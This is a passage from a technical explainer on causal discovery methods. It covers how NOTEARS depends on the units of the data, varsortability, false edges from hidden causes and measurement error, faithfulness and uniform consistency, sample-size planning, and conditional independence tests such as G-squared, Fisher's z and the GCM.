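subject to h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0.

The first term is the squared error from predicting each column with the others. The second is a sparsity penalty, and the analyst chooses its strength λ. The constraint rules out loops. W ∘ W squares each weight, and the trace of the matrix exponential adds up the weighted routes from a variable back to itself. With two variables, h(W) = 2 cosh(w₁₂w₂₁) − 2, which is zero only if at least one weight is zero.

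The optimiser usually starts with all weights at zero. It solves a series of unconstrained problems that penalise cycles more and more heavily, until h is almost zero. The result has many small nonzero weights, some of which may still form cycles, so NOTEARS sets every weight with an absolute value below a cut-off to zero. Zheng and colleagues used a fixed cut-off, which they call suboptimal, and left a data-driven choice to future work.

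DAGMA, a successor from 2022, measures loops with a log-determinant instead of the matrix exponential. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (Deng, Lee and Aragam, 2026) outlines its procedure. DAGMA minimises the acyclicity term plus μ times the data-fitting loss. It then lowers μ, so that acyclicity counts for more, and minimises again, starting from the previous solution. Researchers have since run DAGMA on features of language models.

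The acyclicity term penalises loops but doesn't identify which arrow in a loop is wrong. *Exploiting Non-Negativity in DAG Structure Learning* (2026) points out that the gradient of the usual constraint is zero at every DAG. The empty starting graph is a DAG, so the first step depends only on the data-fitting terms. For NOTEARS, the main one is the squared error, which depends on the units of each column.

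### An edge that depends on the units

Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and two independent columns. The first has a standard deviation of 1, and the second is a length with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The analyst uses no sparsity penalty and a cut-off of 0.3.

The fitted weight of an arrow from the first column to the length is 10r. Since r has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, the weight has a standard error of about 0.32. The weight is therefore above 0.3 or below −0.3 in about 34% of samples. An arrow in the other direction would have a weight of r/10, which is far too small to pass the cut-off.

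The first of these arrows reduces the squared error more. Either arrow explains a share r² of the variance of the column it points to, which reduces the squared error by 100r² if that column is the length and by only r² if it is the other column. The optimiser therefore keeps the arrow from the column with the smaller variance to the one with the larger.

Now suppose the analyst converts the length to metres. Its standard deviation becomes 0.1, so it has the smaller variance and the arrow reverses. The edge weight is still 10r, so the same samples produce a false edge with the opposite causal claim.

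| Unit of length | Standard deviation | Arrow points to | False edge, λ = 0 | False edge, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metres | 0.1 | the other column | 34% | almost never |
| decimetres | 1 | nearly tied | almost never | almost never |
| centimetres | 10 | the length | 34% | 21% |
| millimetres | 100 | the length | 92% | 90% |

These figures assume that the optimiser finds the best acyclic fit.

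The last column shows that a sparsity penalty doesn't remove the dependence on units. For a single arrow, NOTEARS shrinks the covariance of the two variables towards zero by the penalty λ, then divides it by the variance of the variable the arrow starts from. Covariance also changes with the units, so a penalty of 0.1 is strong when the length is in metres and almost irrelevant when it is in millimetres.

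Standardising every column to variance 1 removes the problem. Two otherwise unconnected columns then get an edge only if the absolute value of their correlation exceeds λ plus the cut-off. With 1,000 rows and no sparsity penalty, a cut-off of 0.3 is more than nine standard errors from zero, so twenty columns of noise will almost never produce a false edge. With 100 rows they produce about 0.5 false edges on average, and with 50 rows about six.

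However, the cut-off can also remove real effects. On standardised data, it removes a lone real effect of 0.2 at almost any realistic sample size, while a significance test would detect that effect with enough data. Standardising also gives the two directions of a single edge exactly the same squared error, so the direction of the arrow NOTEARS draws depends on numerical details of the optimisation. An analyst can avoid interpreting such arrows by converting the output to a CPDAG.

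### Varsortability

The preference for arrows into high-variance columns can also make a method look better than it is. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) prove in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that if A causes B linearly, minimizing squared error gives the right direction exactly when A has the smaller variance. Causes commonly have smaller variance than their effects in simulated data, because an effect gets variance from its causes and from its own noise.

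Reisach and colleagues call the match between variances and causal order *varsortability*. They measure it as the share of directed paths in the true graph that start at a variable with a smaller variance than the one they end at, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means sorting the columns by variance recovers a correct causal order, and 0.5 means the variances carry no information about the order.

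Benchmarks for causal discovery often draw positive or negative edge weights between 0.5 and 2 in size. Two-thirds of these weights are larger than 1 in size, which is enough to give the effect a larger variance than its cause if the pair has no other connections. In simulations by Reisach and colleagues, average varsortability was above 0.94 for linear effects and above 0.71 for common non-linear ones.

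To test how much the algorithms rely on the variables' variances, each one was run on raw data and on a standardised copy. The data came from random graphs with 10, 30 or 50 variables, with 1,000 rows per dataset. NOTEARS was run without a sparsity penalty. The tests also included a deliberately naive method, *sortnregress*, which sorts the columns by variance and regresses each one on those before it.

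On the raw data, NOTEARS did very well, but *sortnregress* did about as well. On the standardised data, NOTEARS did far worse and recovered neither the true DAG nor its equivalence class. A greedy search that used squared error as its score failed in the same way, so the failure comes at least partly from the score, not only from the continuous optimisation. PC and FGES do not depend on the scale of the data.

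Sorting by variance works even when the effects are non-linear. On one set of sparse graphs, Reisach and colleagues sorted the columns by variance and drew an arrow from each column to every later one. The resulting graphs gave the wrong effect of an intervention for an average of 7.7 pairs of variables, compared with 27.9 when the columns were in random order. This count is called the structural intervention distance.

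Real data may not have this pattern. On the protein-signalling data from the first section, average varsortability was 0.57, close to chance, and no algorithm had a consistent advantage. Using the same unit for every column doesn't guarantee the pattern either. For example, a dart player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both are measured in centimetres, but the dart's distance from the target may well vary less than the player's distance from the board.

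Standardising a simulated dataset does not make it a fair benchmark, because the correlations still contain information about the original variances. In a long chain, variance builds up from one variable to the next, so the fixed amount of noise added at each step makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total. Correlations between neighbours therefore tend to grow along the chain. Reisach and colleagues show that a rule based on this pattern can direct a standardised chain correctly more than half the time, even though the two directions are Markov equivalent.

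### Replies and later methods

It is less clear why the continuous methods behave this way. Reisach and colleagues conjecture that the first few optimisation steps largely determine the arrows' directions. Ng, Huang and Zhang replied in 2024 that varsortability does not fully explain the results, and that the optimiser may also get stuck in poor solutions because the problem is not convex. Neither explanation is a reason to trust the arrows more on standardised data.

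Deng and colleagues change the score itself. For Gaussian data, they use a likelihood that gives each variable its own noise variance, so a variable's units no longer affect which edge direction scores better. They also replace the usual sparsity penalty, which keeps growing with the size of a weight, with one that stays constant above a certain size, much as BIC adds a fixed penalty for each edge.

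With unlimited data and under regularity conditions, this score is provably best for the empty graph whenever that graph can produce the data. This holds for any positive penalty.

Their finite-sample theorem offers less protection against false edges. It guarantees, with high probability, that the order of the variables fits one of the sparsest graphs and that the weights are close to their true values. If the true graph is empty, every order fits, so the first guarantee rules out no false edges. The second still allows many small false weights, which a cut-off would have to remove. The theorem also requires the number of rows to grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of variables. For twenty variables, that is 160,000 rows before constants and logarithmic factors.

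The method did much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. On standardised Gaussian data with 1,000 rows and 10 to 100 variables, Deng and colleagues found that it made fewer errors overall than PC and FGES. They rescaled the variables during the simulation to avoid the patterns that Reisach and colleagues had described. On other kinds of data, they compared its results with random graphs. But all the true graphs had edges, so these experiments do not show how often the method returns an edge when there are none.

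### Sensitivity to penalties and cut-offs

Every method in this section has at least one setting that controls how many edges it returns, and the analyst usually has no true graph to tune it against. In a two-variable example, Machlanski and colleagues regress each variable on the other and take the direction with the smaller prediction error as causal. Changing only the number of parameters allowed in the regressions can reverse the inferred direction.

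The main study ran eight algorithms over grids of settings. The simulated graphs had 10, 20 or 50 variables, usually with 200 or 1,000 rows of data. For each algorithm, the study compared the default settings with the best and worst settings for each type of data, which could be identified because the true graphs were known. It also looked for the single combination of settings that did best on average.

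On small sparse graphs, the defaults usually did nearly as well as the best settings. The worst settings did much worse, mainly because they produced false edges. With the best settings, nearly all false edges disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were missed edges.

The risk from poorly chosen settings differed between algorithms. FGES performed best most often on sparse graphs with linear effects, even when every algorithm used its worst settings. On the protein data, the best earlier result the paper cites had 12 errors, counting edges to add, delete or reverse. LiNGAM, a method for linear effects with non-Gaussian noise, made fewer errors even with its worst settings, while the NOTEARS methods were the riskiest. Part of the difference in risk may arise because NOTEARS was run with 200 combinations of settings and FGES with only 8, which gave NOTEARS more chances to produce a very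 bad result.

The same settings can be applied to twenty standardised columns of noise with 1,000 rows. Considering each pair on its own, the expected numbers of false edges are:

| Method | Setting | Most permissive value in the study | False edges | Default value | False edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | α | 0.5 | 95 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| FGES | penalty discount | 0.001 | 177 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| NOTEARS | λ and cut-off | 0.001 and 0.001 | 180 | 0.1 and 0.3 | almost 0 |

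A penalty discount of 0.001 almost removes the penalty, so few analysts would choose it deliberately. But even lowering the discount from 2 to 1 (the ordinary BIC) raises the expected number of false edges from 0.04 to 1.6, and lowering it to 0.5 raises that number to 12.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude from their best-case results that analysts can trust the edges an algorithm returns, but not the absence of an edge. This is too optimistic for real data, because they used the true graph to choose the algorithm's settings. Their simulated graphs also all had at least as many edges as variables. An analyst whose columns may be unrelated should therefore calculate or simulate how many edges the chosen settings would return on a dataset of the same size with independent columns.

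## What a larger sample cures and what it makes worse

A larger sample can help reduce some false edges but makes others more likely. Two independent columns produce a false edge with probability α however many rows there are, so an analyst who lowers α as the sample grows can make such edges as rare as necessary. If two columns are dependent but neither causes the other, a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect their dependence, until the false edge appears almost every time.

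### A hidden common cause

Suppose an unmeasured gene U drives two measured genes, Y and Z. All three have variance 1, and U affects Y and Z with a strength of 0.316 each, so the correlation between Y and Z is 0.316 × 0.316 ≈ 0.1. If no other column is related to U, conditioning on other columns can't remove this correlation, and PC draws an edge between Y and Z whenever it detects the correlation.

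Fisher's z statistic then has a mean of about √(n − 3) × 0.1, which is 1.0 with 100 rows, 3.2 with 1,000 and 10 with 10,000. Its standard deviation is about 1 at every sample size. The statistic has to exceed 1.96 at α = 0.05 and 3.29 at α = 0.001.

| Rows | Independent columns, α = 0.05 | Hidden cause, α = 0.05 | Independent columns, α = 0.001 | Hidden cause, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 17% | 0.1% | 1% |
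| 1,000 | 5% | 89% | 0.1% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 5% | nearly 100% | 0.1% | nearly 100% |

The smaller α makes false edges from noise fifty times rarer, but the false edge due to the hidden cause still appears once there are enough rows. The same is true of BIC, even though it becomes stricter as rows are added. Under BIC, that edge improves the score in 13% of samples with 100 rows, 71% with 1,000 and nearly all with 10,000.

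With 10,000 rows, the typical p-value for Y and Z is around 10⁻²³. This rules out chance, but a hidden cause is still as plausible as before.

A batch effect can create false edges like this across a whole table. If the measuring machine's temperature influences all twenty columns as strongly as U influences Y and Z, each of the 190 pairs has a correlation of 0.1. At α = 0.05, PC's first round leaves about 32 false edges with 100 rows and about 168 with 1,000, compared with 9.5 for pure noise. Later rounds delete some of them, because each column held fixed carries a little information about the temperature. With k columns fixed, the correlation falls to 0.1 / (1 + 0.1k), which is 0.036 when all eighteen others are fixed. It never reaches zero, so with enough rows PC keeps all 190 edges.

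### Measurement error

Noisy measurement can create a false edge even when every relevant variable has a column. In a chain X → Z → Y with effects of 0.6, the correlation of 0.36 between X and Y disappears once Z is held fixed. But suppose the table contains an imperfect measurement of Z with a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variance comes from Z and the rest is random error. Its correlation with X, and with Y, is 0.6 × √0.8 ≈ 0.54. With the measurement held fixed, the correlation of X and Y is

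(0.36 − 0.36 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.36 × 0.8) = 0.072 / 0.712 ≈ 0.10.

Holding the measurement of Z constant doesn't hold Z itself quite constant, and the remaining variation in Z still links X and Y. The test detects this link as often as it detects the one from the hidden common cause, in 17% of samples with 100 rows and 89% of samples with 1,000. When it does, PC includes a direct edge between X and Y. PC returns the right graph about four times in five with 100 rows, but almost never with 10,000.

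| Reliability of Z's measurement | Remaining correlation of X and Y | Rows for an even chance of a false edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 380 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1,400 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 5,100 |

Random error in X or Y doesn't have this effect. It weakens that variable's correlations with all the others by the same factor, so holding Z fixed still brings the correlation between X and Y to zero. Money for better data is therefore better spent on measuring the variables that are supposed to separate others. Averaging two measurements of Z with independent errors raises its reliability from 0.8 to 0.89 and lowers the remaining correlation to 0.06, whereas doubling the number of rows makes the false edge more likely.

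### A false edge that survives infinite data

The third source of lasting errors is cancellation. Jahn and colleagues give a four-variable example, which becomes easy to follow with simple weights. Let X₁ and the noise terms N₂, N₃ and N₄ be independent with variance 1, and let

X₂ = X₁ + N₂
X₃ = X₂ − X₁ + N₃
X₄ = X₂ − X₁ + N₄.

The true graph has five edges. X₁ causes the three other variables, X₂ causes X₃ and X₄, and there is no edge between X₃ and X₄. Substituting the first equation into the others gives X₃ = N₂ + N₃ and X₄ = N₂ + N₄. The two routes from X₁ to X₃ cancel exactly, as do the two from X₁ to X₄.

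X₃ and X₄ have a correlation of 0.5 because both contain N₂. The only way to separate them is to hold X₁ and X₂ fixed together, which fixes N₂ = X₂ − X₁. PC never tries this, even if every test gives the right answer:

1. With nothing held fixed, X₁ is independent of X₃ and of X₄, so PC deletes both edges.
2. With X₂ held fixed, X₃ and X₄ still have a partial correlation of 1/3, so their edge stays.
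3. PC would now have to hold X₁ and X₂ fixed, but X₁ is no longer a neighbour of X₃ or X₄.

PC then finds that X₂ is in neither the separating set of X₁ and X₃ nor that of X₁ and X₄, so it draws X₁ → X₂, X₃ → X₂ and X₄ → X₂. The finished graph has one false edge, two missing edges and two reversed arrows. Conservative PC returns the same graph because it takes its extra sets from the same reduced neighbourhoods.

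The usual remedy of lowering α makes the problem slightly worse. If a chance correlation keeps the edge between X₁ and X₃ in the graph, PC can run the missing test and delete the false edge. This happens less often at a lower α.

Testing more sets, as Jahn and colleagues' algorithm does, would remove the false edge but would not determine which way the arrows point. A different graph, with X₃ and X₄ as causes of X₂ and weights chosen to cancel differently, could produce the same distribution. The correct output therefore leaves those directions undetermined.

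If the cancellation is only approximate, more data does help. With a weight of −0.9 instead of −1 on both direct effects of X₁, the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is 0.07, and a test at α = 0.05 needs about 770 rows for a 50% chance of detecting it. With a weight of −0.99, the correlation is 0.007, and the test needs about 77,000 rows for the same chance. Each time the cancellation gets ten times closer to exact, the required sample grows by a factor of a hundred.

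### Pointwise and uniform consistency

No sample size is therefore large enough for every graph. This does not contradict the proofs that PC and related algorithms converge on the truth, because those proofs establish only pointwise consistency, which Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) distinguish from uniform consistency in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*. A procedure is pointwise consistent if, for each fixed distribution, some sample size makes its error probability as small as desired. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size does this for all the distributions.

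In their example, X is the number of cigarettes smoked in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z is everything that influences both. Z is unmeasured. In standardised units, Z affects X with strength a and Y with strength c, and X affects Y with strength b. The covariance of X and Y is b + ac. When a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72, the covariance is zero even though smoking has a large effect on disease.

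Faithfulness rules out this exact cancellation. An analyst who assumes faithfulness and knows that X comes before Y can conclude that X does not cause Y if the two are independent. If they are dependent, the analyst must report no conclusion. If b is 0.70 instead, the distribution is faithful and the correlation is −0.02. With 1,000 rows, a test at α = 0.05 misses this correlation about 90% of the time, and the analyst then wrongly concludes that smoking has no effect. With 100,000 rows, the test nearly always detects it. But if b is 0.718, the correlation is −0.002, and the test again misses it 90% of the time, even with 100,000 rows.

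Robins and colleagues prove that for every sample size, there are two distributions that cannot be distinguished using the data but correspond to different causal effects. The result covers classical tests, Bayesian tests and scores, so switching from PC to GES does not avoid the problem. They also prove that if there may be unmeasured common causes, no valid confidence interval for the causal effect shrinks to the true value as the sample grows.

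How much this matters depends on how often near-cancellations occur. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the effect strengths come from any continuous distribution. Robins and colleagues add that ordinary statistical practice also relies on faithfulness. For example, a researcher who drops a variable from a causal study because its regression coefficient is small has treated an independence as proof of no effect. As a point against faithfulness, they cite a count showing that four variables can have 18,300 different patterns of conditional independence, of which DAGs can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000.

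### Strong faithfulness and a shrinking α

A uniform guarantee is possible if we rule out near-cancellations as well as exact ones. For Gaussian data, strong faithfulness does this by assuming that whenever the graph implies a dependence, the absolute value of the corresponding partial correlation is greater than some constant λ. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) shows that any positive λ is enough, and that λ = 0 is essentially ordinary faithfulness. It also argues that an assumption this strong is nearly necessary unless the analyst has substantial background knowledge. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* responds to Robins and colleagues with a narrower assumption that applies only to triangles, which are sets of three variables with an edge between every pair.

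Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, use a bound of this kind to show how α should fall. Let c be the smallest non-zero partial correlation in the distribution. They set

α = 2(1 − Φ(√n · c/2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In effect, PC then reports a dependence only if the estimated partial correlation is larger than c/2. This is halfway between zero and the weakest real dependence, so both kinds of test error become rare together.

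For c = 0.1 and the twenty columns of noise, the rule gives:

| Rows | α | False edges among twenty noise columns | Chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 22 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.025 | 4.8 | 98.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.0004 | 0.08 | 99.98% |
| 10,000 | 0.0000006 | 0.0001 | nearly 100% |

By 5,000 rows, the rule removes almost all edges caused by noise. It does not protect against non-causal dependence, because the last column applies equally to a real effect of 0.1 and to the hidden common cause. Kalisch and Bühlmann assume that there is no such dependence, that the data are Gaussian, and that the number of neighbours each variable has is limited. Under these assumptions, the probability of a wrong skeleton falls exponentially in a power of n, even if the number of variables grows as fast as any fixed power of n. The result also allows c to shrink, as long as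 it shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

The analyst does not know c, but for a fixed graph Kalisch and Bühlmann give a second rule that does not require it. This rule sets the cut-off on the partial correlation at roughly D/√(ln n), for any positive constant D. The cut-off eventually falls below every real dependence, but it shrinks very slowly. With D = 0.3, it is 0.11 at 1,000 rows and still 0.08 at a million. The guarantee is again pointwise, because the sample size at which it takes effect depends on c.

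### How common near-cancellations are

Exact violations of faithfulness form a surface of zero volume in the space of effect strengths, while violations of strong faithfulness form a layer around that surface with positive volume. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) calculates lower bounds on this volume when each effect strength ranges from −1 to 1.

Weak effects alone take up much of the space. A graph whose skeleton is a single ring of p variables has p weights, and each weight is smaller than λ in a share λ of the space. With ten variables and λ = 0.1, at least one weight is that small in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the space. Cancellation between the two routes around the ring adds surfaces at least as large as the surface on which one weight is zero. In simulations, the volume grew considerably as the skeleton gained cycles. Allowing larger weights reduces the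 lower bounds, but only very strong effects make them small.

Reducing λ helps, but it requires more data. At λ = 0.01, weak weights take up about 10% of the space for the same ring, but matching the error rates in the 5,000-row line of the table above would then require 500,000 rows.

Real effects need not be spread evenly between −1 and 1, so these shares don't estimate how often a real dataset violates strong faithfulness. Jahn and colleagues found frequent violations in their 1,000 random models even though those models had no weak weights to begin with. Every weight was between 0.5 and 2 in size before the variables were rescaled to variance 1.

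### Finite-sample bounds

A bound on the required sample size has to include some minimum strength of dependence. Wadhwa and Dong (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Causal Discovery*, derive one for discrete variables. They assume that every dependent pair differs from independence by more than ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the variables held fixed have M possible combinations of values, a single test needs about

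β · max( √M / ε², min( M^(7/8) / ε, M^(6/7) / ε^(8/7) ) )

rows, where β depends on how reliable the test has to be.

For ε = 0.1, this is 100β rows with no variables held fixed, 800β with six binary variables fixed and about 550,000β with eighteen. The algorithm they analyse may test every pair of variables given every subset of the others, which is up to 50 million tests for twenty variables. They require every test to be correct and add up the error probabilities, so β has to grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of tests.

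The bound has unspecified constants, so we can't use it to decide how many rows to collect. It does show how many tests and rows background knowledge can save. If an expert can guarantee that two variables are always enough to separate any pair without an edge, the number of tests falls from 50 million to about 33,000, and the hardest test needs 200β rows instead of 550,000β. Wadhwa and Dong propose measuring expertise by the number of rows it saves.

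### What simulations find

*Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data* (Constantinou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of 15 algorithms on data from six networks of 8 to 109 discrete variables. Sample sizes rose in tenfold steps from 100 to 1,000,000 rows. Each combination of network and sample size had one clean dataset and up to 15 damaged ones, with missing values, incorrect values, merged categories, removed variables or combinations of these. Each kind of damage affected 5% or 10% of the values or variables. The study produced about 10,000 graphs and took seven months of computing time.

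They conclude that results on clean simulated data may overestimate performance on real data by 10% to more than 50%. That range is for the accuracy of the whole graph, so it does not separate false edges from missed ones. Two of the ways they damage the data match the cases worked out above. Removing a variable can turn it into a hidden common cause. Making 5% of the entries wrong in a balanced binary column gives it a reliability of 0.81, roughly the value at which the false edge between X and Y had an even chance of appearing with 380 rows.

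Constantinou and colleagues also found that score-based methods were generally more accurate than constraint-based ones, although a better score did not always mean a more accurate graph. Kalisch and Bühlmann, who measured something different, had preferred the constraint-based PC to the score-based GES because they wanted a shorter list of reliable edges. In their simulations, GES found more of the true edges but also returned more false ones, while 91% of the edges that PC returned were correct, a far higher share than for GES.

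Simulations that give every edge the same standardised strength are more useful for planning. One set tested Tetrad's algorithms on random graphs of 10 to 100 variables, with effects of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 and between 50 and 102,400 rows of data. For effects of 0.1 in graphs with 20 variables and 20 edges, GRaSP, an algorithm that searches over orderings of the variables, found fewer than 10% of the edges with 400 rows and nearly all with 3,200.

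More data did not always improve the results, even though these simulations had no hidden causes or measurement error. With effects of 0.3, the share of FGES's edges that were correct peaked at 200 to 400 rows and then declined.

A graph can also contain many false edges even when the false positive rate is low. With 40 variables, 40 edges of strength 0.1 and 1,600 rows, PC at α = 0.05 found 96.6% of the true edges and correctly left out 96.8% of the absent ones. But 740 pairs had no edge, so the average graph contained about 24 false edges alongside 39 true ones.

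### What small samples miss

In a small sample, a missing edge is weak evidence that there is no effect. With 100 rows and α = 0.05, PC misses a real effect of 0.1 in 83% of samples. In the Tetrad simulations with 20 variables and 30 edges of strength 0.3, PC at α = 0.01 or 0.001 found only about three to six edges with 50 rows. An analyst who took the 24 or more missing edges as evidence of no effect would be wrong about all of them.

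Missed dependences also produce false arrows, which can become more common as the sample grows before becoming rarer. This happens with the earlier chain X → Y → Z, which PC drew as a collider, if the effects are now 0.3 and X and Z therefore have a correlation of 0.09. At α = 0.001, PC draws the false collider in about 1% of samples with 50 rows, because it rarely detects both edges. With 400 rows, it detects both edges almost every time but usually misses the correlation between X and Z, so it draws the false collider in about 92% of samples. This falls to 38% with 1,600 rows and 4% with 3,200.

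The Tetrad simulations with 20 variables and 30 edges of strength 0.3 show a similar dip. At α = 0.001, the share of PC's arrows that were correct fell to just above half as the sample grew from 50 to about 400 rows, and returned to its starting level at about 1,600 rows. The dip was much weaker at α = 0.01 and absent at 0.05 and above. For the single chain with 400 rows, raising α to 0.05 lowers the chance of a false collider from 92% to 56%. A small α therefore reduces false edges in noise but makes false colliders more likely among real, moderately strong effects.

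### Planning a sample size

The starting point is the smallest partial correlation the analyst wants to detect. If a test holds k variables fixed, the number of rows it needs is about

n = ((z₁ + z₂) / r′)² + k + 3, with r′ = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

Here z₁ is the cut-off for the chosen α (1.96 for 0.05 and 3.29 for 0.001), and z₂ depends on the desired power (0.84 for 80%). For k = 0, the formula gives:

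| Smallest partial correlation | One edge, 80% power, α = 0.05 | One edge, 80% power, α = 0.001 | All of twenty edges, 90% chance, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 180 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 190 | 420 | 840 |
| 0.1 | 780 | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| 0.05 | 3,100 | 6,800 | 14,000 |

These are minimum figures. PC keeps an edge only if every test of it finds a dependence, so r has to be the weakest partial correlation among those tests, which is often smaller than the effect itself. Orienting edges takes more rows than finding them. In the chain with effects of 0.3, PC has to detect the correlation of 0.09 between the two end variables to avoid the false collider, which takes about 2,100 rows for 80% power at α = 0.001. For a whole graph, an analyst should simulate data with the planned number of variables and the weakest effects of interest, run the chosen algorithm with the settings planned for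 the real data, and count the errors at several sample sizes.

The plan also needs an estimate of the largest artefact, meaning the strongest dependence that batch effects, known measurement error or plausible hidden causes could produce between two variables when neither causes the other. If artefacts could be as large as the effects of interest, more rows won't distinguish them, and the money is better spent on measuring the suspected common cause or on an experiment. If they are clearly smaller, the analyst can require a minimum partial correlation as well as significance. Suppose the effects of interest have partial correlations of at least 0.3 and the artefacts at most 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.2 and 1,000 rows, a single test will accept an artefact of 0.1, or miss an effect of 0.3, in fewer than one in a thousand samples. More rows make both errors rarer, but the cut-off excludes real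 effects weaker than 0.2.

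## Choosing a conditional independence test

The sample sizes in the last section assume a test that suits the data. With an unsuitable test, two variables that are independent given a third can appear dependent, and a larger sample makes this error more likely. Which test is suitable depends on the type of data, the form of the relations between variables, the number of variables conditioned on, and whether the rows are independent.

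### Categorical and continuous data

For categorical variables, the usual choice is the G-squared test. It sorts the rows into groups that share the same values of the variables held fixed. Within each group, it compares the number of rows in each cell, O, with the number expected if X and Y were independent, E. The statistic is

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E),

summed over all cells in all groups. If X and Y are independent within every group, G² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. When both are binary, it has one degree of freedom per group.

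G-squared assumes nothing about the form of the relation, but it needs enough rows in each group, and the number of groups doubles with every binary variable held fixed. Suppose X and Y are binary and have a correlation of 0.1 in every group. With 1,000 rows and α = 0.05, the chance of detecting this is:

| Binary variables held fixed | Groups | Rows per group | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
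| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 89% |
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 58% |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 | no usable test |

A group with a single row adds nothing to G², and the chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable well before groups get that small. Large conditioning sets therefore make PC delete real edges between categorical variables.

Fisher's z is the default test for continuous variables. It linearly regresses X and Y on the variables held fixed and tests whether the residuals are correlated. If the data are jointly Gaussian, this partial correlation is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given those variables. Each variable held fixed reduces the effective sample size by only about one row, so holding ten fixed hardly matters in a table with 1,000 rows. But Cai, Li and Zhang (2021) warn in *A Distribution Free Conditional Independence Test with Applications to Causal Discovery* that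 partial correlation has little power against nonlinear dependence and can exceed its nominal error rate when the data are not Gaussian.

### A common cause with a curved effect

Suppose Z is standard normal, and X and Y each equal Z² plus independent noise of variance 2. Z² also has variance 2, so X and Y have a correlation of 0.5. They are independent given Z, and the correct skeleton is X — Z — Y.

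Fisher's z cannot detect this independence. Positive and negative values of Z affect X in the same way, so the best straight line through a plot of X against Z is flat. Subtracting a flat line doesn't change the correlation, so the partial correlation of X and Y given Z is still 0.5. With 100 rows, the test almost always reports a dependence, and a larger sample will not correct this error.

The correlation between X and Z is zero for the same reason, so PC usually deletes that edge and the one between Y and Z. It then returns a single edge between X and Y, with Z unconnected, which is wrong about all three pairs. Conditioning on Z² as well as Z would bring the partial correlation of X and Y to zero. Plotting the regression residuals against Z would show that this term is missing.

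Cutting Z into categories may seem safer, since it doesn't require a straight line. But Z still varies within each category, and this variation still links X and Y. If every category has the same number of rows, the average correlation that remains within categories is:

| Categories of Z | Remaining correlation | Typical z with 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 7.3 |
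| 20 | 0.14 | 4.3 |

All of these values are above the cut-off of 1.96 for α = 0.05. Splitting Z at its median does not reduce the correlation, because Z² has the same distribution in both halves. With twenty categories, about 96% of the remaining covariance comes from the two outermost ones, where Z varies most. Any fixed number of categories leaves some correlation, which the test will detect if the sample is large enough.

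The same problem occurs with linear effects. In the chain X → Z → Y with effects of 0.6, conditioning on whether Z is above or below its median leaves a correlation of 0.17 between X and Y. This is the measurement-error case from the last section, because a median split measures a Gaussian Z with a reliability of 0.64.

### When only the spread changes

Fisher's z can also fail when the average of X doesn't depend on Z. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives an example in which X and Y each equal Z times their own independent noise. The returns of two shares might behave like this if Z measures market turbulence. On turbulent days both shares move a lot, but in unrelated directions.

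X and Y are independent given Z, and their partial correlation is zero, but the formula for Fisher's z assumes that the size of X's residuals is unrelated to the size of Y's. Here, large residuals occur together, which makes the variance of the sample correlation three times what the formula assumes. A test at α = 0.05 therefore falsely rejects independence about 26% of the time, whether the dataset has 1,000 rows or a million.

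### Tests for relations of unknown form

Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which lets the analyst use any regression method. The GCM predicts X from Z and Y from Z, and multiplies the two residuals in each row to get a product Rᵢ. The test statistic is

T = √n · (mean of the Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of the Rᵢ),

which is approximately standard normal if X and Y are independent given Z and the regressions are good enough. With a flexible regression method, such as boosted trees, the GCM handles the squared cause. It also handles the turbulent shares, because the denominator measures how much the products actually vary. It can even be used when X or Y is binary, with a regression that predicts the probability of a 1.

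"Good enough" means that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n. Each one can shrink slowly, because the bias in T comes from the product of the two regressions' errors. In the squared-cause example, suppose each regression has a mean squared error of 0.05, compared with a noise variance of 2, and both make the same errors in the same places. With 1,000 rows, T then has a mean of 0.79 instead of 0, and the test wrongly rejects independence about 12% of the time at α = 0.05. If the regressions are no better with 10,000 rows, it does so about 71% of the time. An analyst who collects more data therefore also needs to make the regressions more flexible.

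The GCM can only detect a dependence between X and Y if their covariance given Z is nonzero on average. If X raises Y when Z is positive and lowers it when Z is negative, as in Y = XZ + noise, the covariances cancel when averaged over Z, and the GCM misses the dependence at any sample size. Shah and Peters suggest also testing transformed versions of the variables and using the largest statistic, with a threshold adjusted for taking the maximum. Here, replacing X with XZ would reveal the dependence. The analyst has to choose the transformations without looking at the data.

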